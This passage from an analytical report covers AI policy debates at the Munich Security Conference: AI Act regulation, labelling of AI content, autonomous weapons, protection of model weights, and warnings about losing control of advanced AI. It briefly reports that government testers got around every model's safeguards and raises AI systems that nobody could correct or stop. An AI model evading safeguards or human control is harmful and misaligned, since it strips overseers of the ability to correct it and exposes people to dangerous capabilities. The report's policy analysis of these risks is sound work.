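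None of these numbers can show the AI Act's effects. The European Parliament and member states agreed on the law only in December 2023, after the years that Pauly's figures describe. It sorts uses of AI into risk categories and restricts them accordingly, so its effect on a company depends on what the company's product is for. If European founders were already leaving for America, the AI Act was not the original reason. Zaharieva spoke of "better development opportunities" there, which might mean more investment, a larger single market or lighter regulation. Gallagher's argument depends on lighter regulation being the main attraction, but his reported remarks offered no evidence that it was.

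### The panel on AI and democracy

The same disagreement came up in the 2025 panel on AI and democracy, which Gina Neff of Cambridge University moderated. Plattner took a middle position. She said Europe needed regulation because the technology of malicious actors might otherwise overrun it, but it also needed its own experiments and inventions, or it would come to depend on others.

She therefore wanted to revise the AI Act rather than scrap it. According to Ermert, she called for work to start at once on a "version 1.2" of the law and said legislators should learn to change laws faster and drop whatever had not worked. In effect, she accepted Gallagher's point that fixed rules age badly when technology moves quickly, but not that fewer rules are always better.

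Plattner also proposed specific additions to the Digital Services Act, the European law on the duties of online platforms. She wanted to deny accounts to bots and label AI-generated content. Platforms could also distinguish private opinions from company statements and mark paid content. People should be able to sign what they publish so that others can check that it is authentic. She said these additions would cost nothing, although finding the bots would cost money.

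Kent Walker of Google objected that legislators should first examine the effects of such proposals. He said studies had shown that once people see labels on AI content, they automatically believe whatever has no label. Ermert's account does not identify the studies, so the size of the effect is unknown. If a platform labels seventy of the hundred fakes it carries, viewers are better protected against those seventy, but viewers who have learned to rely on labels may trust the other thirty more than they would have before. Whether labelling helps on balance depends on how many fakes it misses and how much more people trust content without a label.

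Google would have to do much of this labelling, so Walker had a commercial reason to stress the drawbacks. A year earlier, the company had promised in the AI Elections Accord to work on technology for identifying AI content or certifying its origin. His objection appears to conflict with that promise, although a company can consistently support a voluntary measure and oppose a legal duty.

Plattner's proposal for signatures partly meets his point. A broadcaster could sign its footage with a secret digital key, and a viewer's software could then confirm who had signed it and that nobody had altered it since. "Technically, cryptographically, that's peanuts," she said, provided the technology companies cooperated. Because the mark goes on the genuine recording, a forger gains nothing by leaving it off. The disadvantage falls on honest people who do not sign, such as a bystander who films an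 attack on a phone. A signature also shows where a recording came from, but not that its contents are true.

Walker was also asked about global standards. He praised the work of international bodies including the OECD and the United Nations, but said that in the end each country makes its own rules, reflecting its "respective cultural values". His answer implied that there was little prospect of the global standard that the European legislator Eva Maydell had wanted in 2022, or of Wang's UN institution.

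Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, considered it dangerous to treat any limit on the power of American technology companies as a gift to China. She urged European regulators not to give in to pressure from the new US administration. Governments had spent a decade discussing the dominance of a few online platforms, and she thought they should not now let the same companies control AI as well. She pointed to proceedings the US Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden, and wanted the G7 countries to resist the idea that regulation is "a dirty word".

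Kak's conclusion was predictable, since her institute campaigns for stricter control of these companies, but she had found a gap in the argument. The interests of the largest American companies are not necessarily those of American or European AI as a whole, since a rule that stops a dominant company from shutting out competitors may help smaller ones develop something better. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, made the same point, saying that concentrating markets and key technologies in a few hands was bad for innovation and diversity. If she is right, some regulation speeds up innovation. The claim is plausible, but neither she nor Kak is reported as giving an example from AI, and it is as poorly supported as Gallagher's opposite claim.

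Virkkunen was less combative about the rules themselves. At the Munich Cyber Security Conference that week, she had promised "simplification and harmonization" of European digital law. The Commission would begin by looking for overlaps between the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. This was less than Vance or Gallagher wanted, because the Commission could remove duplicate paperwork without weakening any protection.

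In October 2025 the Munich Security Conference held a roundtable in Brussels on European technology policy. The conference's *Taking Stock of Europe's "Tech Stack"* (2025) noted that the Commission had already made "competitiveness" the guiding principle of its policy. In November the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, including more time for companies before the rules for high-risk systems applied. The Next Web reported that participants at the Munich meeting of February 2026 were discussing the AI Act and data protection as questions of security.

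## Military AI and the risk of losing control of advanced systems

Some speakers at Munich worried that AI could do great harm in three ways, whichever country led its development. Armed forces might let weapons choose and attack targets with little human control. Dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, might spread from a few developers to many states and groups. And a developer might build a system so capable that nobody could correct or stop it. These dangers need different remedies. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop anyone from stealing an AI model, and a developer could still lose control of a well-guarded model.

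### Schmidt's comparison with nuclear weapons

At the 2022 meeting, Eric Schmidt said that as AI became more powerful, "eventually, we will have a proliferation problem for AI" similar to the one with nuclear weapons. Pauly and Carr did not name the session, but the Munich Security Conference listed him for only one, the late-night conversation on AI. Nuclear arms control had its own session in the main hall the night before.

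Schmidt's analogy holds in that a few states and companies are ahead, others want what they have, and each new owner adds to the risk of misuse or accident. It is weaker as a guide to stopping the spread. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made in large plants where inspectors can weigh the material and notice if some is missing. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. The thief can then easily make a thousand more copies. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back.

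The nuclear comparison works better before a model is trained, because governments can restrict training chips somewhat as they restrict uranium enrichment equipment. But running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. Export controls might delay a rival's own model by years but do little to stop the rival from using a stolen one, although they would limit how many copies it could run at once.

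General-purpose models are also harder to ban than warheads, because a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may help someone else make a poison. Nuclear power poses a similar problem, but governments can limit how far a country enriches its uranium. No equally clear line separates safe chemistry advice from dangerous advice.

At the 2025 meeting, British Technology Secretary Peter Kyle offered some evidence that dangerous capabilities were growing. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* describes tests of advanced models by the British government's AI Safety Institute. Kyle said that in 2024 models performed at PhD level for the first time on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that the testers could get around the safeguards of every model they tried. Safeguards include the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous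 requests. Users who get around them can use a dangerous capability without stealing anything.

Kyle gave no scores and did not name the models. Answering questions about biology is much easier than growing a pathogen in a laboratory, so his results are better evidence about what models know than about whether a novice could build a weapon with their help. He had told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, but he said the government would share those results with allies and not discuss them in public.

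### Weapons that select their own targets

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Much military AI does less. It might combine readings from several sensors, or steer a drone when the enemy jams its radio link, while a soldier still decides whether to fire.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the clearest call for limits on military technology on the opening day of the 2024 conference. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Munich Security Conference*, he described the New Agenda for Peace, a set of proposals that governments were to discuss at a UN summit that September. The agenda called for "new norms and frameworks to regulate new technologies in the military domain". Guterres did not mention autonomous weapons by name or say what the norms should forbid.

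Guterres was blunter later, at UN meetings. UN Geneva's *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported his warning to the Security Council that humanity could not let "killer robots" take control of warfare. The news site Common Dreams reported that at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, he called for a ban under international law. He was probably restrained at Munich because his speech was short and covered many other subjects, including Gaza, Ukraine, debt and climate, not because he was unconcerned.

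German officials at the 2025 meeting spoke of military AI mainly as something to acquire. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, wanted Europe to keep its technological advantage, and Claudia Plattner mentioned drone control only as an example of AI's many uses. In a later account, *AI in Military Systems*, Barad (2025) called the rapid advance of AI-powered military systems a key focus of that year's conference, but he cited no session on the subject and named only one speaker, Kyle, on hackers and fraud. Barad also wrote that Britain and the AI company Anthropic would develop systems together for "national security priorities". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* instead describes an agreement on public services and scientific research. Barad's account is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons were prominent in the main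 programme.

Defence technology had a regular place at the Innovation Night, the side event on the eve of the conference. *MSC Innovation Night 2023* (Munich Security Conference, 2023) lists Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, General Philippe Lavigne, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, and executives from Siemens Energy and Boston Consulting Group. The organisers chose partnerships as the theme for 2024. *MSC Innovation Night 2024* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) describes the whole alliance as having accepted the need to speed up innovation, with disagreement only about how.

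Neither announcement mentions AI. Some of the start-ups that pitched in 2024 worked on tasks for which developers often use AI, such as combining data from several sensors or giving commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. Speakers may well have discussed AI and its limits, but the organisers had presented the evening as being about faster adoption. The next day Guterres asked for new rules. The Munich Security Conference's *Public Events* page describes the Innovation Night as an "open" dialogue between politicians and innovators, but gives no agenda for AI.

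On 14 February 2025, the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute held a side event at the Amerikahaus on how military AI affects civilians, titled "Automating Human Security" (TUM IEAI, 2025). The institute's director, Caitlin Corrigan, opened with the scale of recent conflict, citing more than 117 million displaced people worldwide and over 470 million children living in conflict zones in 2023. Hichem Khadhraoui, who heads the Center for Civilians in Conflict, described how people in Ukraine encounter AI-enabled drones in daily life.

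Eirini Ntoutsi, a professor at the German armed forces' university in Munich, explained why such systems can go wrong. People often cannot follow how a model reaches its decision, and its data may be out of date or come from an AI. Someone also has to choose what the system should optimise. Tuning a targeting system to miss as few fighters as possible, for example, would tend to make it mistake more civilians for fighters, while tuning it to spare civilians would make it miss more fighters. Better data can reduce both errors, but someone still has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

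Christoph Lütge, the institute's other director on the panel, suggested borrowing from the ethical frameworks for self-driving cars. He added that users can trust AI only if they know how safe it is. The comparison with cars has a limit, which came up later in the discussion. Unlike a passenger who can decline to get into a driverless car, people who encounter AI in a war, such as villagers watched by a drone, often have no choice about it.

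Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI, in effect disagreed with Guterres about what to do next. He said that rules work best when governments make them in advance, which is hard in fast-moving wars where companies and individuals now matter as well as states. He thought it might be better to work in the field and define acceptable military use there than to write new frameworks. This would be quicker, and the people writing the rules would know how soldiers use the systems. But an army is more likely to accept limits if its enemy must accept them too, and working in the field cannot guarantee that.

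Schmidt returned to the subject at Munich in February 2026. The Sociable quoted him as saying, "Algorithmic warfare is the future," although he added that he was not endorsing it. By then he had a direct interest in the field. Gardels writes in *AI & Drones* that Schmidt had been heavily involved in developing AI-powered drones for Ukraine through two ventures, White Stork and Swift Beat.

### Protecting frontier models and making them reliable

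The day before the 2024 meeting opened, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *Three Questions for the Munich Security Conference* (2024), which concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The group asked how governments could better assess and respond to AI risks, whether they should help companies protect their models from theft, and how developers could ensure that advanced systems are reliable.

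The group wanted governments to recruit leading AI researchers, treat AI safety as a national security priority and support the new AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. It argued that American companies were far from able to prevent theft by a well-resourced adversary, and that neither companies nor governments could fix this alone. It was also concerned that competition would push developers to build more powerful systems before they could rely on the existing ones. It therefore argued that developers should establish that a system is reliable before releasing it, and that governments should agree on common standards for managing the risks.

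The group expected AI to be "a central topic" of the conference. The panel "HackGPT?" came closest to addressing the group's questions. Plattner partly answered the first by calling for more experts who understand AI. She also discussed prompt injections, but these expose only data that someone has given the model, while a thief with the weights can run the whole system and remove its safeguards. The BSI recorded nothing about theft of models or tests before release. The AI Elections Accord included a promise to assess models for misuse, but only for deceptive election content.

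Kyle answered the first question more fully in his speech a year later. He said Britain had built the largest government team devoted to understanding AI's capabilities and risks, and that the team worked with the leading companies to test their models. He did not discuss protecting those models from theft. He promised that the tests would be neither a "barrier to market access" nor a "blocker to innovation", which fell well short of what the Center for AI Policy wanted on reliability.

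On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Like the Munich accord on deceptive election content, the commitments were voluntary, but they also covered risks from what a model might be able to do.

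The organisers responded in the Munich Security Conference's *MSC Welcomes the “Frontier AI Safety Commitments”* (2024). Christoph Heusgen, the chairman, welcomed the initiative and praised its "transparency and accountability". He did not mention the promise to hold back a dangerous model or the protection of weights. The rest of the statement was largely about elections. The organisers called the Seoul commitments a "welcome complement" to the accord and wanted to use the momentum to strengthen work against deceptive content before the European, British and American votes. (They counted 23 signatories to the accord by then, three more than at its launch.)

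This emphasis is understandable, because the conference had convened the accord and several large elections were approaching. Still, the organisers had a chance to discuss the dangers of highly capable systems and used it mainly to promote their existing project.

### Warnings about loss of control

In 2024, Guterres named two threats with "existential dimensions" besides nuclear war: the climate crisis and "the risks of uncontrolled Artificial Intelligence". By "uncontrolled" he could have meant AI that its makers cannot stop, or AI that governments have failed to regulate. The context favours the second reading, because he had just recalled how the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, and he went on to complain that countries had taken no effective steps against any of these threats. He mentioned AI only once more in the speech, among problems that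 the drafters of the UN Charter had not foreseen.

On 14 February 2025, Kyle said that "losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems" would be "catastrophic", particularly with artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He based the warning on the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. According to Kyle, the report raised the possibility that harm would come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He was thinking of agents, which carry out long tasks with few human instructions, and admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risk.

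He did not explain how people might lose control, or what his government would do if a test found that a company could not control its model. This gap matters because he wanted to avoid losing control "at all costs" but had ruled out using the tests to keep products off the market. Earlier in the speech, he had rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented AI as a way out of a decade of slow growth.

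Kyle used the speech to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its scientists would study how AI could undermine human control. This was his gravest warning, but the UK government left it out of its press release, which lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) gave the same list ten days later when he explained the new name to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The organisers had announced "the future of AI" as a theme for that Friday, but the government did not name his session, so it is uncertain whether he spoke in the main programme.

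The published speeches of Guterres, Wang Yi and JD Vance contain no other explicit warning about loss of control. Nor do the organisers' yearly summaries or the accounts of AI discussions by the BSI and Monika Ermert. Company leaders, including Brad Smith of Microsoft and Kent Walker of Google, reportedly spoke about elections, labelling and regulation. The closest remark from 2023 is Wang's inclusion of AI in a list of new security threats.

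These records cover only part of what people said. Heads of government gave many other speeches, and recordings of the main-stage panels may contain further remarks. The Munich Security Conference holds its roundtables off the record or under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Record noted that defence and intelligence officials also hold talks that are not on the public agenda. These officials are the most likely to know about secret military systems or classified tests, so the lack of public warnings is only weak evidence that they were unconcerned.
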